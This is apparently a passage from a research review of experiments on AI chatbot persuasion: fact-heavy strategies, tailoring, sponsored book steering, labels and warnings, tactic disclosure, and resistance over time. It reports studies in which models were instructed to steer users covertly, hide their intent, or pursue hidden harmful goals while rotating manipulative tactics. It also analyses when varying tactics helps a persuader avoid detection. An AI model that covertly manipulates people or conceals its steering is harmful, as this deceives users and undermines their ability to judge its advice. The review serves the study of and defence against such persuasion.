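| Storytelling | Tell personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the audience's core values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The information strategy brought the total effect to 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction.

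As a rough estimate from these figures, a persuader that split its conversations evenly among the six specific strategies would average about 8.5 points, a fifth less than with information alone. Alternating between information and debate would lower the average by only about half a point, or 5%. In the payoff model described earlier, two tactics this close are worth mixing once recognition can remove more than about 5% of the better one's effect. But the debate strategy also relied heavily on facts, so people might come to recognize both as the same tactic.

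Information ranked first in three of the four sets of conversations that the three experiments produced. In the other set, debate added 1.97 points and information added 1.41.

Models that could choose their own strategy were less persuasive than models that had to concentrate on facts. In the third experiment, the free-choice models made 12.4 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the fact-focused models made 21.8. If the number of claims is what persuades people, letting a model vary its approach makes it less persuasive because the other tactics take up space that facts could have filled.

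### Why facts win, and what they cost

Across the eight instructions, those that produced more claims also persuaded more, by 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is very uncertain. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% for models post-trained by their developers.

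A persuader might try to vary everything except the facts, putting the same twenty claims into a story for one person and a debate speech for another. This would preserve most of the effect if the claims are what persuade people. But every listener would still hear a chatbot produce one statistic after another, and they could learn to recognize that pattern.

The AI's claims were often inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, using a model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved people by 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

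The errors do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may instead be a side effect of producing as many claims as possible. They make the best tactic riskier when the audience checks claims, which gives a persuader a reason to use fewer factual claims even if nobody would recognize the tactic.

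### Choosing the best of many drafts

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the models more persuasive through training. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations made no detectable difference. Using a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion, worked much better. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, this raised the persuasive effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points, a 51% gain and the largest the researchers report from post-training.

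The same method added only 0.63 points to models from leading developers, which already moved people by 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too consistent, so the reward model had less to choose from. If the predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts is on average about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, so the gain is proportional to how much the drafts' predicted effects vary.

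If this explanation is right, repetition hurts a persuader even when nobody recognizes its tactics. But people may still receive similar replies when the drafts vary. The reward model gave higher scores to replies with more facts, which added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. The persuader benefits from writing twelve different drafts but still sends each person the fact-heavy one.

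### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the information strategy against skilled people. Four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three, which were about UK policies, the AI moved people further than every group of human persuaders:

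| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen their own issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with coached debaters.

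That limit also gives a rough measure of how much persuasive effect an AI loses by making its tactic less conspicuous. Participants found the limited AI more humanlike, but its effect fell by 4.2 points from about 14. The researchers changed length and speed together, so a persuader that only slowed down might lose less. Concealment also had a drawback for the persuader in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where a chatbot helped people shop for books.

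The human persuaders varied their tactics more than the AIs did. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. However, this comparison relies on the persuaders' own descriptions, and they chose their approach, so the better persuaders may have favored a particular one. The researchers gave every AI the same strategy in these three experiments, so the results can't show whether a different strategy would have worked better.

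### Getting people to act

Facts are no longer the most effective tactic when the persuader wants people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by an average of 19.7 percentage points.

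That experiment compared eight strategies. Choosing freely among the other seven did best, raising signing by 23.7 points. Helping people form a specific plan to act came second (21.2), and leading them from smaller commitments to larger ones came third (20.6). Presenting facts about the issue did worst (16.2), although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions of the petition. Choosing the wrong strategy could lose nearly all the effect on opinion, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but only about a third of the effect on signing.

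In one condition of the first experiment, each model received one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts, which is close to having a persuader choose its tactics at random. This condition raised signing by 13 points, compared with 12 for the information strategy, but changed opinions by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.20. Randomizing therefore didn't reduce signing, but it reduced the effect on opinions by about two thirds. The 200 prompts may contain far fewer than 200 distinct tactics. People also had too few conversations to learn to recognize any tactic, so the comparison measures what a persuader loses by choosing at random, but not what it could gain by avoiding recognition.

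The model succeeded when it could choose its tactics freely, which suggests that combining tactics can help a persuader even before anyone recognizes them. People in the free-choice group afterward reported nearly all the psychological effects that the separate strategies were meant to produce. But the model may have used much the same combination on everyone, and people could learn to recognize that too.

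The right facts can still prompt action. In the fourth experiment against human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised the share of the bonus people gave by 21.3 percentage points, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The best tactic thus depends on the goal, but a charity has the same goal in every conversation.

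### The dispute over tailoring

A persuader would also have reason to vary its tactics if different people responded to different ones. Researchers disagree about how much tailoring a message to the person helps, partly because they have tested different things.

The best evidence that personalization has a small effect comes from the experiments that compared eight instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that also included details such as age, education and party, or used a reward model that received this information. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none of the methods added more than one point. There were enough participants for the researchers to be confident that the benefit was real but small.

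Lin and colleagues, who studied conversations between voters and chatbots, at first seemed to find a much larger effect from personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that three of Lin and colleagues' experiments gave everyone answers tailored to their stated political preferences. A later analysis of the conversations ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers and found no significant difference between the groups. The earlier result may have arisen because a chatbot can personalize more when people tell it more, and people who open up to a chatbot may be easier to persuade anyway. Randomly assigning people to tailored or untailored answers removes that problem.

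*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the strongest results in favor of tailoring. Given demographic information about the people it debated, GPT-4 persuaded them more successfully than human opponents did. According to Yazan and colleagues, this worked for weak and moderate opinions but not for strong ones. However, GPT-4's lead over human debaters combines its general skill with any gain from the information, and separating the two requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The experiment included both versions, but with about 300 participants in each comparison with humans, it was far too small to detect a benefit of half a point.

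*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied widely between studies, and the choice of model, the subject and the form of the conversation together explained 82% of that variation. With only 12 estimates, however, several factors together can fit the data well by chance.

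The meta-analysis can't settle the dispute over tailoring because it compares the persuasiveness of models with that of people, not tailored messages with untailored ones. Only one of its 12 estimates, from Salvi and colleagues, involved personalization. The meta-analysis also includes only studies found by May 2025, before the experiments in which AI beat elite debaters.

### When tailoring backfires

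Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring on a subject nobody could already have an opinion about. Their 407 participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for its risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that used the same prepared arguments against the experts with everyone.

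With some participants, the assistant announced that it would explain these arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, and then did so. With some, it was warm, using praise and emojis. The plain assistant, which did neither, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them restored only some of the effect.

In every group, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and the researchers detected no difference between the groups in these decisions. A persuader aiming only to change the decision would therefore have neither gained nor lost anything detectable by tailoring.

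The tailoring in this experiment was easy to notice because the assistant said it was basing its explanation on the person's background. A subtler version might have done better. Explaining flood barriers through someone's hobby may also have made the arguments harder to follow. The result is good evidence against adding personal references to an argument that already works, but it provides little evidence about choosing a different argument for each person.

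### What the experiments personalized

A persuader can personalize the facts it gives, the framing of those facts, or the tactic. The experiments mostly tested facts and framing.

| Experiment | What the model knew about the person | What it could adapt | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics and politics | Facts and framing, usually within an assigned strategy | The same kind of AI without the information | 0.43 points more persuasive |
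| Lin and colleagues, fourth experiment | Stated political preferences | Its answers | A chatbot with untailored answers | No significant difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics | Its side of a debate | Human debaters | More persuasive than people |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies and hobbies | Framing only | The same arguments without tailoring | Less persuasive, unless also warm |

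None of these comparisons isolates the choice of tactic. The experiments with eight instructions assigned most models a strategy at random, so a model might have had to use statistics even when it had information that the listener preferred stories. Only the models with a free choice could have matched the strategy to the person, and the average of 0.43 points includes all the others. The small benefit therefore shows that tailoring facts and framing adds little, but a good match between tactic and person could add more.

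Some findings suggest that varying tactics is unlikely to help the persuader much. Moral reframing and deep canvassing depend more on the listener's values and views than the other strategies do, and they were the two least effective at changing opinions. In the contests with human persuaders, the researchers also divided participants by age, politics, personality and other traits. The AI used one strategy throughout and was significantly ahead in 45 of the 49 groups. Its lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the groups. But these contests compared the AI only with people, and a different AI strategy might have done even better in some groups.

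Averages can also hide people who respond differently. Suppose information moves 80% of people by 12 points and the rest by 5, while stories move the 80% by 7 points and the rest by 13. Information then averages 10.6 points and stories 8.2, close to what the experiments found. A persuader that always chose the better tactic for each person would average 12.2 points, a worthwhile gain. But it would have to guess right more than 71% of the time to do better than giving everyone information. Even with perfect guesses, it would still use information on 80% of people, so its effective number of tactics would be only about 1.6.

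The accuracy of those guesses depends on the kind of data used. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to someone's demographics shouldn't help if those demographics matter little to that person. Personality or moral values might be a better guide. An assistant that has talked with someone for months could learn much more about these than a short survey could.

The evidence is better for matching the tactic to what people already think of the cause. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. A campaign could reasonably give skeptics facts and help supporters make a plan, but it would still be using only two tactics.

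### What persuaders have reason to do

For a campaign that wants to change opinions on policy, these results favor using the information strategy on nearly everyone, because it works best on average and tailoring has added little. When the researchers needed the most persuasive AI they could get to face the debaters, they too gave every model the strategy that had done best before. Rival campaigns that test their messages would probably choose the same strategy, so the public would see the same tactic from all of them.

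When several tactics work about equally well, a persuader loses little by varying them, but it also gains little unless people recognize them. Its choice then depends largely on how often the model used each tactic before training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for each signature, with β at 0.02 as in the earlier examples. If the petition results hold, training would multiply the odds of choosing a plan over facts by about 12. A model that used facts 12 times as often as a plan before training would end up using the two about equally often. If the initial ratio were much higher, the model would still use facts more often after training, even though they are less effective.

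Even a small penalty for recognition could make mixing strategies worthwhile. In the payoff model, mixing the two best single strategies for getting signatures becomes worthwhile once recognition can remove about 1.4% of the better one's effect. However, a persuader might never notice a loss that small.

A persuader may need repeated conversations to keep people persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, they detected no effect on a new donation. If a persuader returned each time with another stream of facts, people would get more practice at recognizing that tactic, which would put more pressure on the persuader to vary its approach. The experiments do not show whether the tenth such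 conversation would work as well as the first.

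## Whether people notice AI persuasion, and whether noticing protects them

Varying its tactics helps a persuader only if people notice repeated tactics and noticing makes those tactics less effective. Either assumption could be wrong. A shopper may never realize that a chatbot is steering her toward a product, or she may realize it and buy the product anyway.

### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tests both assumptions. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books browsed a catalog of 5,495 titles and picked one to receive. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books on display to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that put these books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3.

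The chatbot came in four versions. The first listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally. The second had instructions to steer people toward those books. The third had the same instructions, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. The fourth had instructions to steer people without letting them notice.

Afterward, participants said whether they had sensed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who sensed neither bias nor steering.

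| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the search page had almost no effect and the persuading chatbot had a very large one. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models.

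Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot without a warning reported any steering. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favored (80.1%), so the hard part was becoming suspicious. This was also an easier test than recognizing a tactic, because a person could pass it by sensing that the chatbot was pushing one title too much, without knowing how it made that title attractive.

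The 35.1% for the labeled version may understate how many people saw the labels. The researchers suggest that some participants noticed that a book was sponsored but didn't think of this as bias in the chatbot's advice. But in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of advertisements embedded in chatbot replies, about half of the participants whose chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it. Between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands in the replies, but only 35.2% felt able to tell which content was advertising.

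The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, but they may still have helped. Based on a rough calculation from the published margins of error, they could have given no protection or removed up to about a third of the chatbot's lead over the search page. The versions with and without the warning and labels also ran in separate experiments a few weeks apart.

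Participants could then swap their book for a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers next revealed the experiment's purpose and which books had been sponsored, and let everyone decide again. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three versions that tried to persuade people, including the one with labels, and by a nonsignificant 1.2 points for the search page.

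This is a weak test of whether noticing protects people, because every book came from a list of readers' favorites from the past two decades. Someone who learns that a chatbot pushed a good novel has little reason to give it up, but might have more reason to reconsider a pension plan chosen the same way.

### Hiding by doing less

To study how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had three models label each book description with tactics from a list of eleven, counting a label only if all three agreed. They then compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books.

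The persuading chatbot used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. It also made more unverifiable claims about their reception (43 points) and used more social proof (33 points). Outright false claims were rare (3 points). Nearly everyone therefore encountered praise in nearly every recommendation of a sponsored book, yet more than three quarters of people sensed no steering. People can fail to recognize even a very common tactic, at least in a single session.

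When the chatbot had to hide its intent, it mostly did less of what it had done before:

| Tactic | Gap when persuading (points) | Gap when persuading and hiding it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linking sponsored books to the person's tastes | 65 | 33 |
| Adding caveats and warnings to other books | 55 | 38 |
| Giving other books flat, minimal descriptions | 42 | 8 |

Descriptions of sponsored books had been 67 words longer than the rest, but the gap shrank to 29 words. The measured tactics and language features together accounted for over 90% of the difference in persuasion between the two versions, so any new tactic the list missed could explain little of it. The models could have hidden by switching tactics, but they toned down the ones they were already using.

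Caveats about other books and flat descriptions of them were the tactics most closely linked to success. These may be especially hard to notice, because a shopper would have to spot a lack of enthusiasm for a book she didn't choose. But the models chose when to use each tactic, so some of this link may reflect the kind of person or conversation that prompted the tactic.

When the chatbot hid its steering, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points. The 61.2% for the version that didn't hide includes people who noticed the steering, so it already reflects any effect that noticing had on their choices. Within one session, a company would therefore do much better not to hide, even though some people would notice. It would have reason to hide only if those people later stopped using the chatbot, warned others or complained to a regulator, none of which a single-session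 experiment can measure. A chatbot that rotated among equally strong tactics might have escaped notice with a smaller drop in sponsored choices, but the experiments didn't include one.

### Knowing that an AI wrote it

Several laws and bills require labels on AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a label makes a message less convincing. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label.

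The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about as much with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, plausible range −1.73 to 1.96). The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring it. But the label called the model an expert, which may have offset some distrust, and the experiment took place in mid-2024, when people had less experience with AI.

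Labels seem to affect what people say about a source more than what they do with its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use and share its advice. It also describes one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written.

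A label identifying AI as the author of a message supporting a policy doesn't reveal the motive behind the message. It gives a reader no particular reason to think that someone is trying to manipulate her, and it doesn't make the facts in the message any better or worse.

### Knowing that it wants to persuade

Warnings about motive have done better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants talked with a model instructed to change their views on housing policy in the first experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the second. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

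The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The percentage is less certain than that range suggests, because the researchers could not tell how much of the change was due to persuasion. The model usually argued against the view a person started with, and some people with strong initial answers would have given a more moderate answer the second time anyway. The paper had not yet gone through peer review.

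The warning did not describe any tactic. In the first experiment, the model used either facts or emotional appeals, and the researchers detected no difference in how well the warning worked across tactics and topics. Telling people which side the model would argue for did not make the warning significantly more effective. If the warning works mainly by making people generally suspicious, a persuader that switches from statistics to stories will face the same suspicion.

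This kind of resistance can arise even when the persuader does nothing wrong. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful while trying to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model had learned from sources slanted toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

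The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. After the warning, people wrote more, argued back more and rated the chatbot as less persuasive. A milder message, which said that models have biases and that AI companies try to correct them, protected people significantly less than the partisan warnings did. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's general warning, it gave people no reason to think that the model was trying to persuade them.

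### Naming each tactic as it appears

None of these warnings taught people to recognize a tactic. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 people asked an AI for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The AI had a hidden goal that would harm them, such as nudging them toward risky financial decisions.

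The AI also varied its tactics. It drew on a list of 17, used at most one in each reply, and dropped a tactic after three uses. If it used a tactic in each of seven replies, it therefore needed at least three different ones. It backed off when the user resisted.

After the AI's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tagged reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained the hidden goal it might serve. The other participants talked to the same AI in a plain chat window.

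People who saw no disclosures moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief the AI was promoting. People who saw disclosures naming the AI's tactics moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The disclosures reduced persuasion even though the AI rotated its tactics, because the interface could name a tactic the first time it appeared.

The interface could do so only because it had access to the AI's plan, which stated the tactic before each reply. When two researchers independently labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a model's labels hardly matched theirs. If two researchers with a list of tactics in front of them often disagree about which one a reply uses, an ordinary user is unlikely to learn to recognize the tactics just by encountering them.

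It is also unclear how much of the 78% came from naming tactics. The disclosures also included a general warning and revealed hidden goals, and Orchinik and Rand found a substantial reduction from a general warning alone. The two experiments differed in too many ways for the gap between 48% and 78% to show how much naming tactics adds. In both experiments, people gave their final answers right after the conversation, and someone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulative may be reluctant to admit that it changed their mind.

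Even with the disclosures on screen, people challenged the AI's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed what it said in 28.4% and went along with it in 40.5%. People who went along in more of their messages ended up somewhat closer to the AI's position, but someone who goes along may still privately discount the advice. A persuader that monitors for resistance would have difficulty detecting this private discounting.

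### Judging the persuader and being persuaded

The disclosures changed people's opinion of the AI more than their plans to follow its advice. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51, a drop of 0.84 standard deviations. Their intention to act on at least some of its advice fell by 0.52. Their view of how capable the AI was also fell, but less than their view of how ethical it was.

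*Sensed but Not Told* found a sharper split between judgment and belief. Its 24 participants each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. They wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In two conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

Participants rated the adapting chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 and the ordinary one's at 2.33 before they knew about this. After the researchers told them, ratings dropped by about 1.6 points and the gap between the two chatbots shrank to 0.33. But participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's position about as much after they were told as before. Over the whole session, opinions moved that way in 25 of 47 conversations with the adapting chatbot and 12 of 46 with the ordinary one.

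One participant said of the chatbot's use of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." To resist a persuader's adaptation, people may need to see it in a particular sentence, not just know that it happens. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in opinion change. The order of the conversations may also partly explain the lower ratings.

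The effect of awareness depends on what people become aware of:

| Experiment | What people learned | Judgment | Belief or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No change in perceived accuracy | No significant change |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Some books are sponsored, and which ones | Better at identifying promoted books | No significant change |
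| *Sensed but Not Told* | The chatbot reads bodily signals | Chatbot rated less persuasive | No detectable change |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The chatbot leans toward the other party | Chatbot rated less persuasive | 28% less persuasion |
| Orchinik and Rand | A chatbot may be out to persuade | No significant change in trust in AI generally | 48% less persuasion |
| Smith and colleagues | The tactics and goals behind particular replies | AI rated less ethical and reliable | 78% less persuasion |

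Telling people facts about the author or the technology had little effect on how persuaded they were, but giving them reasons to distrust the persuader's motives reduced persuasion. The sponsored books don't quite fit this pattern, since sponsorship is a motive. Perhaps people are so used to sponsored products that the label no longer makes them suspicious, or perhaps they didn't mind because they liked the books.

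### When varying tactics isn't worth the trouble

These results weaken the claim that a capable persuader would vary its tactics. If people rarely notice a repeated tactic, or notice it but buy the book or change their opinion anyway, the persuader can keep using it. And if people resist because they distrust the persuader's motives, a new tactic won't persuade them.

The earlier payoff model, where c is the persuader's loss from being recognized, gives a rough estimate of whether mixing tactics helps. Suppose 22% of people notice the persuasion, as in the book experiment, and noticing halves its effect on them, roughly as Orchinik and Rand's warning did. Then c is about 0.11. In the earlier example with three tactics, mixing helped only if c was above one sixth, so that persuader would do better to use only its best tactic unless more than about a third of people noticed.

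The threshold is lower, about 0.05, for a campaign choosing between the information and debate strategies, which are nearly equal. But if c is 0.11, the best mix would move people only about 0.2 points (2%) more than information alone.

The true c for a single session may be lower, because these figures combine experiments on different subjects and because people can sense some kind of steering more easily than they can recognize a tactic. It could also be much higher for a company that would lose its customers if they caught it manipulating them, though such a company might protect itself better by persuading less.

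### Whether resistance grows with experience

People may learn to notice AI persuasion over many encounters, but nearly all of these experiments observed only one. A shopper who misses the steering today may spot it on her tenth visit. The fading of an AI's effect over several months doesn't show whether people learn this way, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of human persuaders faded too, and people can forget an argument without learning to resist the next one.

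The most direct evidence comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. On each question, a chat partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

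Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human partners. Claude's lead shrank by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 on the tenth. DeepSeek v3's persuasiveness fell at a similar rate in a second experiment. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive. An AI's persuasiveness can therefore decline within a single quiz, which supports the idea that people learn to resist it.

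What they learned is less clear, but they may have grown tired of the AI's style. Another model counted repetitive features of grammar and rhetoric and found an average of 5.3 in Claude's conversations, 5.7 in DeepSeek's and 3.1 in people's. Simpler measures showed a much smaller difference. About 44.5% of the words in a message from Claude had appeared in its earlier messages to the same person, compared with 43.4% for people.

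Quiz takers may instead have caught the AI being wrong. Claude's success fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but by a statistically insignificant 0.45 points when it argued for right ones. Someone who had learned to distrust its style should have resisted in both cases. But people who already know the right answer will choose it whatever they think of their partner, and Claude succeeded 88.6% of the time when arguing for right answers, so resistance to its style would have been hard to see in those cases.

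Another comparison supports the second explanation. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human partners, the same experience made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the AI's arguments after seeing that it was unreliable, though they explored these patterns after the fact. If they are right, varying tactics would not have helped Claude much, and it would have done better to avoid arguing for answers that its partner knew to be wrong.

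A persuader can also regain lost trust by being helpful. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people repeatedly saw misleading explanations from an AI system, and their trust in it slowly declined. A run of honest explanations restored their trust. Most people's overall trust hardly changed, and only 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral". An assistant that is usually honest and occasionally misleads people might therefore keep their trust, even if it misleads them in the same way each time.

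Longer experience with an AI doesn't necessarily make people more guarded. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who had repeated conversations with an AI about misinformation over a month. Their agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while a measure of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. They questioned the AI more often at first, but by the end the questioning had fallen partway back. The AI was meant to help them, so agreeing with it more may have been sensible, and they had little manipulation to learn from.

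Testing whether people learn to resist a persuader would require them to face it repeatedly over weeks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) roughly did this. In the study, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same topic, such as climate change, and reported after each one how much their opinion had changed. But the dataset includes only people who completed all four sessions, out of 2,644 who registered, so it leaves out anyone who got fed up with the AI and quit. The interface also encouraged everyone to challenge the model from the first week, which may hide any tendency to become more critical with practice. And the study didn't compare a model that repeats its tactics with one that varies them, so even a clear decline in reported opinion change over the four weeks wouldn't show whether varying the tactics would have prevented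 it.

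## What observers can still detect when tactics vary

An AI that varies its tactics can escape notice by people watching for one particular tactic. But its tactics may still fall into a few familiar types, and its writing may still have a recognizable style. People who compare their conversations may find that it used the same tactic on two of them. And however it varies its approach, it has to move people toward its goal, so anyone who can count the outcomes may notice the shift.

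### Teaching families of tactics

People who have learned to recognize one tactic may also recognize others like it. Psychologists have tried to teach this general recognition through inoculation, an idea William McGuire introduced in 1961. Like a vaccine, inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of persuasion so that they can build defenses before they meet stronger versions.

Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues use inoculation to teach people to recognize general manipulation techniques instead of rebutting particular claims. In their game Bad News, players take the role of someone who produces misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that players afterward rate tweets that use common misinformation techniques as less reliable. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 90-second videos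 about emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating ran before YouTube videos and reached about 5.4 million users.

What people learn this way can carry over to new material. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that people also resisted arguments that their inoculation had not covered. But a new argument may use a familiar tactic. Someone who has learned about scapegoating may recognize it when the scapegoat is unfamiliar, but still fall for flattery.

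Spotting a technique doesn't always improve judgment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but better at telling true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to consider accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether inoculation games improve judgment or just make people more skeptical. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments that found better judgment without general distrust. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a reanalysis of the games that found only more skepticism.

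### How few families there are

Guo and colleagues also measured how many groups of tactics misinformation uses. They had GPT-4o describe the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Two researchers then merged the resulting 28,000 descriptions into 48 strategies, and those into 13 groups. More than 99.9% of the claims used at least one of the 13. A persuader could therefore switch among hundreds of specific tactics that all still fall within these groups, a list short enough to teach in a few minutes.

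The list is short because its groups are broad. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of the claims, but honest advice from a doctor also appeals to authority. An observer who treated every match as a warning would distrust nearly everything, so Guo and colleagues added to their lesson a reminder that using a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false.

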